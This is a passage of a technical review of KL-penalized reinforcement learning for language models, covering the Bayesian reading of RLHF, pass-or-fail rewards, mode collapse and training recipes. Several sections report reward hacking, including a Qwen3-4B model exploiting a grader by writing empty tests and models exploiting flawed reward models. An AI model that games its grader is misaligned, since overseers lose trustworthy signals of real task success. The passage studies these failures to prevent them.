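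Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But they didn't measure that rate. Web pages contain many broken or empty transcripts, and Mixtral may be predicting those accurately. In that case, the mistake is using web pages as a model of teachers.

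The experiment was also small, with one base model, one reward and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The agent acted over several turns and didn't control the student's replies, so the experiment doesn't show how a limit of 10 nats would affect a single response. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to display the full failure described in their theorem. But the runs do support one step of the argument, that reinforcement learning can find and amplify a simple pattern to which the imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability.

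### Repairing the reward or the prior

A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that none of this counts against it. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target from reaching it, and here the target is wrong, because the sentiment classifier scores silence highly and the proxy reward models overrate strange text. Dandapanthula and colleagues' example supports this reply, since the posterior there is exact and the error in the reward passes directly into it. But if the reply is right, the Bayesian reading no longer offers the reassurance it seemed to, because a model can be a genuine posterior, only a few nats from its prior, and still exploit the reward in nearly every response.

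If the reward is the problem, developers can fix it. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose asking experts to label outputs that a model tuned on the current reward would produce, with extra weight on the rarer ones. In their example, finding the errors by labeling the reference model's outputs instead takes roughly 1/ε times as many labels. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, their method reduced exploitation, but labeling the reference model's outputs did not.

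*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a "pessimistic" reward model, fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on the pessimistic reward did better without it.

A strong enough penalty can also prevent exploitation of a faulty reward, but it has a drawback. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted tests the model had written itself, so an empty test earned full reward. The table shows results under the system prompt used in training.

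| Training | Correct solutions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the exploit but also most of the improvement. Penalizing divergence only under a different, default prompt kept most of the improvement, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. The untrained model never used the exploit in these tests, so the penalty may have worked by keeping the model from discovering it.

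Cohen and colleagues propose fixing the prior instead. Their reference model keeps the most probable hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reference model then gives A 0.7 and B 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a human for help.

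If the true demonstrator is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A model therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it does from the demonstrator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. The limit also rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. The imitator asks for help less often as it gains experience, but nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it for a large language model. An ensemble of models might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because it might miss an important hypothesis.

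This repair differs from the usual advice to choose a better prior. The ordinary Bayesian imitator correctly leaves some probability on behavior it has no evidence against, as a well-calibrated predictor should. The cautious imitator is a safer reference because it departs from optimal prediction.

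## What does the target become as the KL penalty is weakened?

Developers who train models to reason often set the penalty very low. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common choice. To see what this does to π*, they compare the probabilities of two responses, which makes Z cancel:

ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Lowering β does not change the first term on the right, but it magnifies the second unless the two rewards are equal. The outcome therefore depends on whether the reward is graded, like a reward model's score, or pass/fail, like the output of a program that checks answers.

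### Graded rewards

A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the better response's odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1, by about 22,000 at β = 0.01, and by about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. Using β = 0.001 instead of β = 1 is equivalent to counting the same evidence a thousand times.

The prior can resist this for a while. A better but less probable response y₂ overtakes y₁ when β falls below

(r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / ln(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂))

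In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better one was about 6.7 times less probable under π0. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.132, and the optimum did favor the more probable response at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10. Long texts can differ much more in probability. If the better response is 100 nats less probable, a reward gap of 0.1 outweighs this only when β is below 0.001.

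*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β goes to zero, π* tends to π0 conditioned on the set of responses with the highest reward. A reward model's scores are finely graded, so that set usually contains one response. In the limit, the prior only excludes responses to which it gives zero probability and divides the probability among any responses tied for the highest reward. In the three-reply example, the third reply's probability would approach 1 whether its reference probability was 5% or one in a billion.

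### Pass-or-fail rewards

Specialists call training on the verdicts of a checker reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and let A be the probability that a response from π0 passes. Tuning multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), so the optimum has a pass rate μ given by

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(A/(1 − A))

The table shows the β that gives a pass rate of 90%, and the resulting divergence from π0.

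| Pass rate of π0 | β for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% | KL as β goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Dymetman suggests that developers choose μ and calculate β from it, because the effect of a given β varies by model. It also varies by prompt. With β = 0.23, a problem that π0 solves 10% of the time reaches a 90% success rate, while one it solves 1% of the time reaches only 45%.

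Any two passing responses have equal rewards, so they keep their original relative probabilities at every β. As the KL penalty approaches zero, π* approaches the filtered model, and the divergence levels off at ln(1/A), the smallest divergence possible for a model that always passes.

This is ordinary conditioning on a definite event, the checker accepting the response. Counting the evidence more than once no longer matters, because the likelihoods are 1 and 0, which stay the same when raised to a power. At a finite β, the posterior corresponds to a checker that accepts every correct response but also accepts wrong ones with probability e^(−1/β), which is 37% at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. Weakening the penalty makes the target more like a true posterior if the reward is pass or fail, and more like a plain maximizer if it is graded.

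A small addition to the reward can change which case applies. If the reward also subtracts a little for each token, correct answers of different lengths no longer tie, and the limit is the shortest correct answer. The filtered model conditions on the checker's acceptance, so it keeps every wrong answer that the checker accepts.

### A limit that training can't aim at directly

Dymetman proves that π* approaches the filtered model in forward KL:

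KL(filtered‖π*) = ln(1 + e^(−1/β) · (1 − A)/A)

If A has probability 50% under the base model, the forward KL, KL(filtered‖π*), is 0.31 nats at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. The reverse KL, KL(π*‖filtered), is infinite at every positive β, because π* always leaves some probability on failures and the filtered model leaves none. Any ordinary language model also leaves some probability on failures, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite too, and a developer can't train it by minimizing that quantity. Standard RLHF avoids this problem by aiming at π* with a positive β.

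But the objective then gives little weight to variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, to which π0 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three outputs pass. The table lists J, the average reward minus the penalty, for four candidate models.

| Candidate | Probabilities of the passing outputs | Pass rate | KL from π0 | J, β = 0.1 | J, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
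| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near the filtered model | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Far from it | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| First output only | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model scores highest at both values of β, as the theory predicts. The candidate near it has nearly the right proportions but fails 7% of the time, while the lopsided candidate fails 2% of the time. The lopsided candidate's pass rate is 0.05 higher, but its divergence is 0.78 nats larger, and the objective subtracts β for each nat. The candidate near the filtered model therefore scores higher than the lopsided one at β = 0.1 and lower when β is below about 0.064. At β = 0.01, even the model that always gives the same output scores higher than both candidates.

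### Why limited networks collapse

This ordering matters only when training falls short of the filtered model. For some simple tests, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model, because it would have to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to pass. Reciting a memorized answer requires only the next token of that answer. So a network that can't represent the filtered model may still reach a pass rate near 100% by giving a few answers, and a small β rewards this. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

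Dymetman showed this effect in a small experiment whose outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time under the base model. The tuned model is a bigram model, which chooses each token from the previous one alone, so its third token can't depend directly on the first. Dymetman trained it by exact gradient ascent on J. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, leaving almost none for the other six passing sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered model. At β = 0.1, 97% of its probability was on 000 alone. Results were similar for eight random base models.

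Other bigram models come much closer to the filtered model, but the closest, as measured by forward KL, passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A developer who wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed model.

The bigram model is too limited to keep all nine passing sequences, but that doesn't explain why it ends up with only one. It could pick the first token at random and copy it twice, which always passes and keeps three sequences. Kept in their original proportions, these three are closer to π0 than 000 alone is, so they score higher on J at every β. Gradient ascent didn't find this solution. When Dymetman removed the bigram restriction, so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly, training at small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. So at least part of the narrowing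 comes from the path training takes.

### Aiming at the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues, whose Lean experiments came up earlier, target the filtered model with a family of divergences controlled by a number α. At α = 0 the divergence is forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it tends to reverse KL. A failed response gets a reward of −1. One that passes gets

(filtered(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

up to a maximum of 10. At α = 0, an answer that the model gives half as often as the filtered model earns 1, and an answer that it gives twice as often earns −0.5, so training pushes overused answers back down. As α approaches 1, the ratio stops mattering and all passing answers earn the same.

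They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt and in 256 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |

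Each problem is worth half a point. At 256 attempts, the α = 0.25 model solved four more problems than the untrained model, while GRPO without a penalty solved eleven fewer. On one problem, that GRPO model produced 16 identical proofs.

Kruszewski and colleagues take these results as evidence that the problem lies in reverse KL, not the target, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue for replacing reverse KL in RLVR. But the GRPO run with β = 0.1 suggests that these models were far from any optimum. If the untrained model solved a problem 1% of the time, the optimal model at that β would solve it 99.6% of the time, but the trained model averaged 60.7%. Some of this shortfall may come from poor generalization to the test problems, but the shortfall still makes the experiment weak evidence about what the best reachable model would look like.

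Other methods use the filtered model or the reference differently. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters both the reference and the current model to their correct responses and penalizes the forward KL between the two. The model can then raise its pass rate without penalty, as long as it keeps the proportions among correct answers the same. *SAGE* (2026) keeps reverse KL but reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function, and reports gains on math problems in both single and repeated attempts.

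A developer could also reverse the penalty, to KL(π0‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then β · π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. In the three-reply example with β = 0.1, this gives the replies probabilities of 0.035, 0.025 and 0.94. The worst reply would appear about once in 29 responses, compared with three times in a hundred million under the usual penalty. As β falls, the optimum still concentrates on the best reply, but more slowly than under the usual penalty, and it no longer has the exponential form that the Bayesian reading depends on.

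### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues instead attribute collapse to the target, arguing that a collapsed model has often solved the stated problem correctly. This contradicts the common claim that a KL penalty preserves diversity, a version of which appears in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. With graded rewards, the penalty preserves diversity only if β is large compared with the differences in reward between good answers. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target's correct answers are as varied as π0's at every β, so a stronger penalty adds no variety among them. Any benefit from a stronger penalty, such as the higher score at 256 attempts in the Lean experiment, must come from how training approaches the target.

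GX-Chen and colleagues tested their bonus for rare good answers, described earlier, by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under π0. With the bonus, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The ordinary runs only partly fit the explanation that collapse is the correct solution. Since both numbers earn the same reward, π* gives them the same probability ratio as π0. A model that never outputs 2 is therefore close to the optimum only if π0 almost never output it. The runs that collapsed to 2 are not optimal for any β, because 2 was the less likely number under π0.

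They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with one reward model and scored it on new prompts with another. The average score was 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with the bonus, and 1.60 with both the bonus and the reversed penalty. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62, respectively. The standard errors were about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so only the combined version is clearly ahead. One measure of how much the answers differed in meaning didn't improve. In two drug-design tasks, the bonus increased the number of good molecules found by 4% to 12%, often less than the variation between runs.

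### Repeated rounds and the effective β

How concentrated the target is depends on the number of training rounds as well as β. If a developer repeatedly trains to the optimum and makes the result the new reference model, the exponents from successive rounds add, as noted earlier, so k rounds give the same optimum as a single round with coefficient β/k. In the three-reply example with β = 1, the second round moves the model only 0.28 nats from its own reference but leaves it 1.11 nats from the original π0. The tenth round moves it less than 0.001 nats from its reference but leaves it 2.99 nats from π0. A developer who tracks only the current round's penalty would therefore miss how far the model has moved from π0.

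Repeated rounds lead to the single best response when rewards are graded, and to the filtered model when rewards are pass-or-fail. Further rounds don't change the filtered model, because conditioning twice on the same certain fact is the same as conditioning on it once.

Such resets are common in long training runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that as the model moves away from the reference, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, making updates progressively smaller. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also updates the reference during training, and finds that β = 0.0001 works better than 0.001. With such a recipe, readers can infer little about the final target from β unless the developers also state the number of resets.

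The same argument applies to training without a fixed reference. Suppose that each update maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, with coefficient 1/η. Optimization theorists call this mirror descent. Each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(η · r), so after T updates the model is proportional to π0 · exp(η · T · r), which is π* with

β = 1/(η · T)

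With η = 0.01, stopping after 100 updates gives β = 1, and stopping after 1,000 gives β = 0.1. Early stopping therefore sets an effective β, even though no penalty term includes π0. This may be why the KL penalty acted so much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the exact case, the KL penalty and early stopping select points on the same path of reward-tilted distributions.

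### When the steps are not exact

Ordinary policy-gradient training follows a different path. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the ratio between two responses changes under plain gradient ascent on the average reward, when each response has its own adjustable score:

rate of change of ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = π(y₁) · a(y₁) − π(y₂) · a(y₂)

Here a(y) is the response's reward minus the current average. Suppose a good response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 60%, the best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the good response's term is 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.06 and the best response's is 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.03. The ratio of the good response's probability to the best one's therefore rises, whereas an exact update would have lowered it. The probabilities of two responses with equal rewards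 also drift apart, because the more common one gets the larger update. This could explain the runs that collapsed to a single number.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. It proves that plain policy gradient, even with exact gradients, first makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A fixed KL penalty of any strength doesn't help, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to end up close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after the best response has almost disappeared.

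Resetting the reference avoids this trade-off because several rounds, each with a strong penalty, can add up to a large total change. Huang and colleagues prove that, for simplified models with fixed pretrained features, the number of samples and steps that several algorithms with resets need depends on how often the base model produces the best response. On a small problem similar to the one in their proof, a version that reset its reference every 100 steps converged sooner than plain policy gradient, and the best response became steadily more probable.

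Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. They note that the i-th round of resets has the same optimum as a fixed reference with coefficient β/i, provided the earlier rounds converged. Yet resets gave better results. They think this is because resets lead training toward flatter regions, where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect the reward and the reward model was more accurate. Their proof of the link between flatness and accuracy assumes continuous actions, whereas text is made of discrete tokens, but they also observed the correlation in language models.

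## What is left of the argument when training drops the KL penalty?

When β is zero, the objective is the average reward, and π0 matters only as the model that training starts from. Several well-documented recipes for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty, so the formula for π* can't support the Bayesian reading of those models.

### Who still uses the penalty?

Two papers from March 2025 argued for dropping the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system for training models to reason at length. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary for this training because a model that learns long reasoning can end up far from where it started, whereas RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the penalty is unnecessary when a program scores answers by comparing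 them with known solutions. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model where the learned reward is accurate, but such a program doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

There is less evidence that dropping the penalty improves results. Qwen2.5-32B scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with the DAPO system, compared with 30 with standard GRPO. The DAPO paper lists the gain from each of five changes, but removing the KL term is not one of them. Checkers can also have loopholes, as did the programming grader that accepted empty tests.

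Published training recipes have since differed on whether to keep the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped it, calling this common practice, and reports that training neither over-optimized the reward nor became unstable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) had used a β of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version of the previous model. About a fifth of the prompts used in reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning model are general chat, where another language model scores each response from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't cover these prompts, because such a judge can be wrong about unfamiliar text. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the model and its reference didn't both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, also set β to zero.

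Other developers keep the KL penalty but often make it weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. At that strength, one extra unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength by domain and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Two experimental papers from November 2026 still use fixed penalties, with a β of 0.01 in *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) and 0.04 in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026). *fg-expo* (2026) relaxes the penalty on batches that are hard for the model and tightens it on easy ones.

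*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence for a different purpose. Its developers trained more than ten expert models, each for a different domain, and then trained one student to minimize a weighted sum of KL(student‖expert) over the experts. If the weights add up to 1, the optimal student's distribution for a prompt is proportional to the product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If every expert were exactly π0 reweighted by its own exponentiated reward, the optimal student would have that form too. But the divergence only keeps the student near the experts, however far they have moved from the base model.

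### What does the penalty in the code optimize?

Even a recipe that keeps the KL term may not have π* as its optimum. GRPO estimates the divergence from the tokens it samples. For a sampled token t, let u = π0(t)/π(t). The usual estimate is

u − ln u − 1

Its average over tokens drawn from π is KL(π‖π0), as it should be. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that when developers put this estimate directly into the loss, as GRPO does, its gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of KL(π‖π0). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give the gradient for one token as (1 − u) · ∇ ln π(t). Averaged over tokens from π, the first part vanishes, leaving

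−Σ π0(t) · ∇ ln π(t)

This is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the reversed penalty. With one-token responses, training would therefore move toward the optimum under the reversed penalty, which doesn't have the exponential form. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers remove this bias by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when they sampled it.

Longer responses bring another problem, because the usual implementation penalizes each token only for its own divergence and leaves out its effect on the divergence of later tokens. Yao and colleagues add the later tokens' log-ratios to each token's penalty. In their main large-model experiments on mathematics, this increased the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, and the model drifted less from its reference.

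GRPO also changes the reward. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and often divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that with this division, pass-or-fail rewards, and unlimited samples, training maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the pass rate. Suppose π0 passes 10% of the time and β is 0.23. Under the ordinary objective, the best pass rate is 90%, because beyond it the penalty grows faster than the reward. With GRPO's version and an exact KL penalty, the reward is still growing about 3.3 times as fast as the penalty at 90%, and it keeps growing faster all the way to 100%. The optimal model therefore always passes, and it is the filtered model itself.

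### Does training stay close without the penalty?

Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote Gao and colleagues' paper, had already responded to Korbak's argument that he expected a well-tuned PPO could do without the penalty, because its updates limit how fast the model changes. Hilton was discussing training that changes the model only slightly. Korbak found this plausible and replied that clipping and early stopping act as implicit KL penalties, so methods that use them still update a prior.

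Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious. They don't believe the formal result, convergence to variational inference, holds for implicit regularization. But they think the result is only suggestive about real training anyway, and they take Gao and colleagues' experiments as a sign that the choice between explicit and implicit regularization may not matter much.

Hilton's condition is now harder to meet. DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and its developers put the cost at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. With this much training, how close a model stays to its starting point depends on what the implicit restraints limit.

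Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in each round of training, but not the total change over many rounds. PPO and GRPO compare each token's probability with its probability under the model that generated the current batch. Once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, they stop increasing a rewarded token's probability. DAPO sets this upper ε to 0.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% in one round. The next round starts from the new value, so the token can reach 90% in 19 rounds. A one-in-a-million token would need 56. DeepSeek-R1's training used an ε of 10, which allows an elevenfold increase per round, because a lower value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance. If a developer makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

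Sampling from the model itself is a stronger restraint, at least early on, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. If a kind of solution has a probability of one in 1,000, a group of 16 responses contains it less than 2% of the time, and a group in which every response fails provides no signal. Exact updates would also lead to the filtered model, which is the closest model to π0 that always passes. But each new batch comes from the current model, so once a rare solution becomes common, training can reinforce variations on it that π0 would almost never have written.

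The number of training steps also matters. With exact updates, stopping early sets an effective β, as the previous section showed, and this β keeps falling as training continues. DeepSeek-R1's developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. With β at 0.001, this short schedule provided much of the protection against reward hacking that the KL penalty provided in InstructGPT.

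Local restraints can also fail. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with GRPO on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Without a KL term, the error rate rose during training. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this by keeping the updates stable. It penalized distance from the model that had generated the batch, and there was no pretrained prior for it to preserve.

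### What does the model forget?

If reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point, it should damage old abilities less than supervised training does. The intermediate versions of DeepSeek-R1 fit this prediction. Its developers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. The second step raised 19 of the 21 reported benchmark scores. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. The largest drop was on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 77.0 to 73.2. Before the second step, the fine-tuned model was weaker on several tests than R1-Zero, which the developers trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA. Benchmarks can miss other changes, though, and a model can keep its accuracy while its outputs become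 less varied.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish two ways a model can forget an old behavior. It can stop producing the behavior, or it can keep producing it in a distorted form. In their analysis, training on reverse KL causes little distortion when the old and new behaviors are very different, because the distortion shrinks exponentially as the difference between them grows. But the old behavior keeps its share of the probability only if the target distribution includes it, as noted earlier, and training on average reward alone provides no such target.

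TTT-Discover and OAPL illustrate the difference. TTT-Discover strongly favors high rewards and keeps the old behavior only if its KL penalty is strong enough. If the penalty is weak, all of the probability can move to the behavior with the higher reward. OAPL's target is a frozen reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward, so how much of the old behavior it keeps depends on how probable that behavior was under the reference model.

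This theory can't explain why a model trained with almost no penalty forgets little. A more likely reason is that the old and new abilities are mostly used on different prompts. A reward for solving equations doesn't depend on how the model writes letters, so any change in its letters is a side effect of shared parameters. A KL penalty measured only on mathematics prompts wouldn't directly control that side effect either.

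### Sharpening or new abilities?

Researchers also disagree about what the model gains from training. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tracks it over 32 attempts per prompt because average reward can't distinguish a model that has become more reliable from one that can solve new problems.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes growing evidence, including Yue et al. (2025), that RLVR mainly improves the search among solutions the base model could already reach. The Lean experiments in the previous section fit this pattern, because after GRPO without a KL penalty the model proved more theorems with one attempt but fewer with 256 attempts.

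Conditioning accounts for the gain but not the loss. With a pass-or-fail reward, π* passes every training problem at least as often as π0 does, so it can't do worse on them at any number of attempts. If a trained model solves fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model, either training did not reach the posterior or the model generalized badly to the test problems. Some people take such a result to show that reinforcement learning only reweights the base model, but it is also evidence that the reweighting was not Bayesian.

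Liu and colleagues found signs that some apparently new abilities were already present in the base model. DeepSeek-R1's developers had described an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model began to stop and reconsider its work. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

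They also show how a poor baseline can exaggerate what training adds. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH500 problems when they gave it only the question, 50.6% with the prompt format designed for Qwen's mathematics models, and none with DeepSeek-R1's format. A developer who started with DeepSeek-R1's format could mistake the recovery of an old ability for a new one.

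Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested whether sharpening alone could produce the gains. They trained the same models with two different rewards and no KL penalty. One rewarded correct answers. The other was the base model's log probability for the response, which makes probable responses more probable whether or not they are correct. After 500 steps, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on MATH-500 with the correctness reward. With the sharpening reward, it reached 63.5% when they stopped early but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. The most probable responses tend to be short, so the model had learned to write very little. On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for correctness beat every form of sharpening they tried.

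Mittal and colleagues conclude that task rewards provide something sharpening can't. This is convincing, but it doesn't count against the Bayesian reading, because sharpening in their sense is not conditioning. In the three-reply example, sharpening by squaring the reference probabilities and rescaling them raises the first reply, which earns nothing, from 70% to 88%, and the average reward falls from 0.35 to 0.12. Conditioning on the reward instead moves probability toward the other two replies. A Bayesian would expect evidence about correctness to improve on the prior's confidence. The accuracy figures are also for single attempts, so they don't show whether the trained models can solve problems that the base model never would.

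Yuan and Xie report a theoretical limit on such discoveries, proved by Foster and colleagues in 2025. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to get close to the KL-regularized optimum is at least of the order of

min(C, exp(r_max/β))

where C is the largest factor by which π* raises any response's probability. Suppose that π0 solves a problem once in a million attempts and β is 0.01. The second term is astronomically large, so C sets the limit, and training may need about a million samples to find the solution.

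Yuan and Xie argue that part of the apparent ceiling comes from how developers present the task. They trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with the same reinforcement learning algorithm in two formats. The model's input was the starting position followed by its past moves in the first format, and the current position in the second. On Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the models scored 2.5% with the first format and 76.1% with the second. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, they scored 0.2% and 75.0%. On Sudoku, where the first format already worked well, they scored 92.3% and 97.1%.

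This is strong evidence that a plateau in one format is not a limit of reinforcement learning in general. It is weaker evidence against reweighting, because changing the input also changes the reference distribution. A base model may produce good moves far more often when its input includes the current position than when it has to reconstruct the position from a list.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and π0 gets each one right once in 16 attempts. It would complete all ten about once in a trillion attempts, so training that rewarded only finished solutions would almost never give a reward. If the developer also rewards each correct step, the model can learn the steps one after another, succeeding at each new step about once in 16 samples at first. By any practical pass@k test, the model would have gained a new ability. Its final distribution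 could still be π0 conditioned on solving the problem, with a KL divergence from π0 of about 28 nats. Yuan and Xie note that reports of new abilities often depend on such dense rewards or on other specialized designs.

### Which claims survive?

The formula for π*, its uniqueness and the identity for J hold only if π0 is fixed, β is positive and the penalty is KL(π‖π0). If β is zero and the reward is pass-or-fail, the filtered model is only one of many policies that maximize the objective.

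A weaker claim still holds without the KL penalty, using an effective β. If updates are close to exact and training is short, the model should lie near a reward-tilted version of π0, even though no penalty term includes π0. Korbak's reply to Hilton is reasonable in this case. The reply also applies when the reference is reset a few times, if each round comes close to its optimum, because the exponents in the reward tilts add.

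Long training undermines this claim. The effective β approaches zero, so even exact updates eventually preserve π0's proportions only among responses that tie for the highest reward, and real updates may not preserve those either. The model might still have the base model's variety, calibrated uncertainty or ordinary habits, but the Bayesian result no longer gives a reason to expect them. Developers can still measure KL(π‖π0) after training, although this restrains the model only if someone acts on the result. For any model that always does something π0 does with probability q, this KL is at least ln(1/q) nats.

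The RLHF conditioning hypothesis, by contrast, is about how a model generalizes, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, so removing a term from the objective can't refute it. After thousands of unpenalized steps, a network might still work by predicting what a careful problem-solver would write. But Hubinger and colleagues hoped the KL penalty would make the hypothesis true, and that hope doesn't apply to a model trained without one.

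## Do tuned models behave like reweighted base models or like reward seekers?

Evidence for or against the conditioning hypothesis has to come from trained models. Some researchers, working mostly with preference-tuned chat models, compare a tuned model's outputs with its base model's and look for a simple reweighting that connects them. Others study models after long reinforcement learning on tasks. They alter what a model has learned about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and check whether its behavior changes to match. The difference in training may explain any disagreement between the two groups' results.

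### Comparing preference-tuned models with their starting points

The formula for π* makes one prediction that a developer can check without knowing the reward. Raising exp(r/β) to the power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ, so the optimum for β/λ is proportional to

π0(y)^(1−λ) · π*(y)^λ

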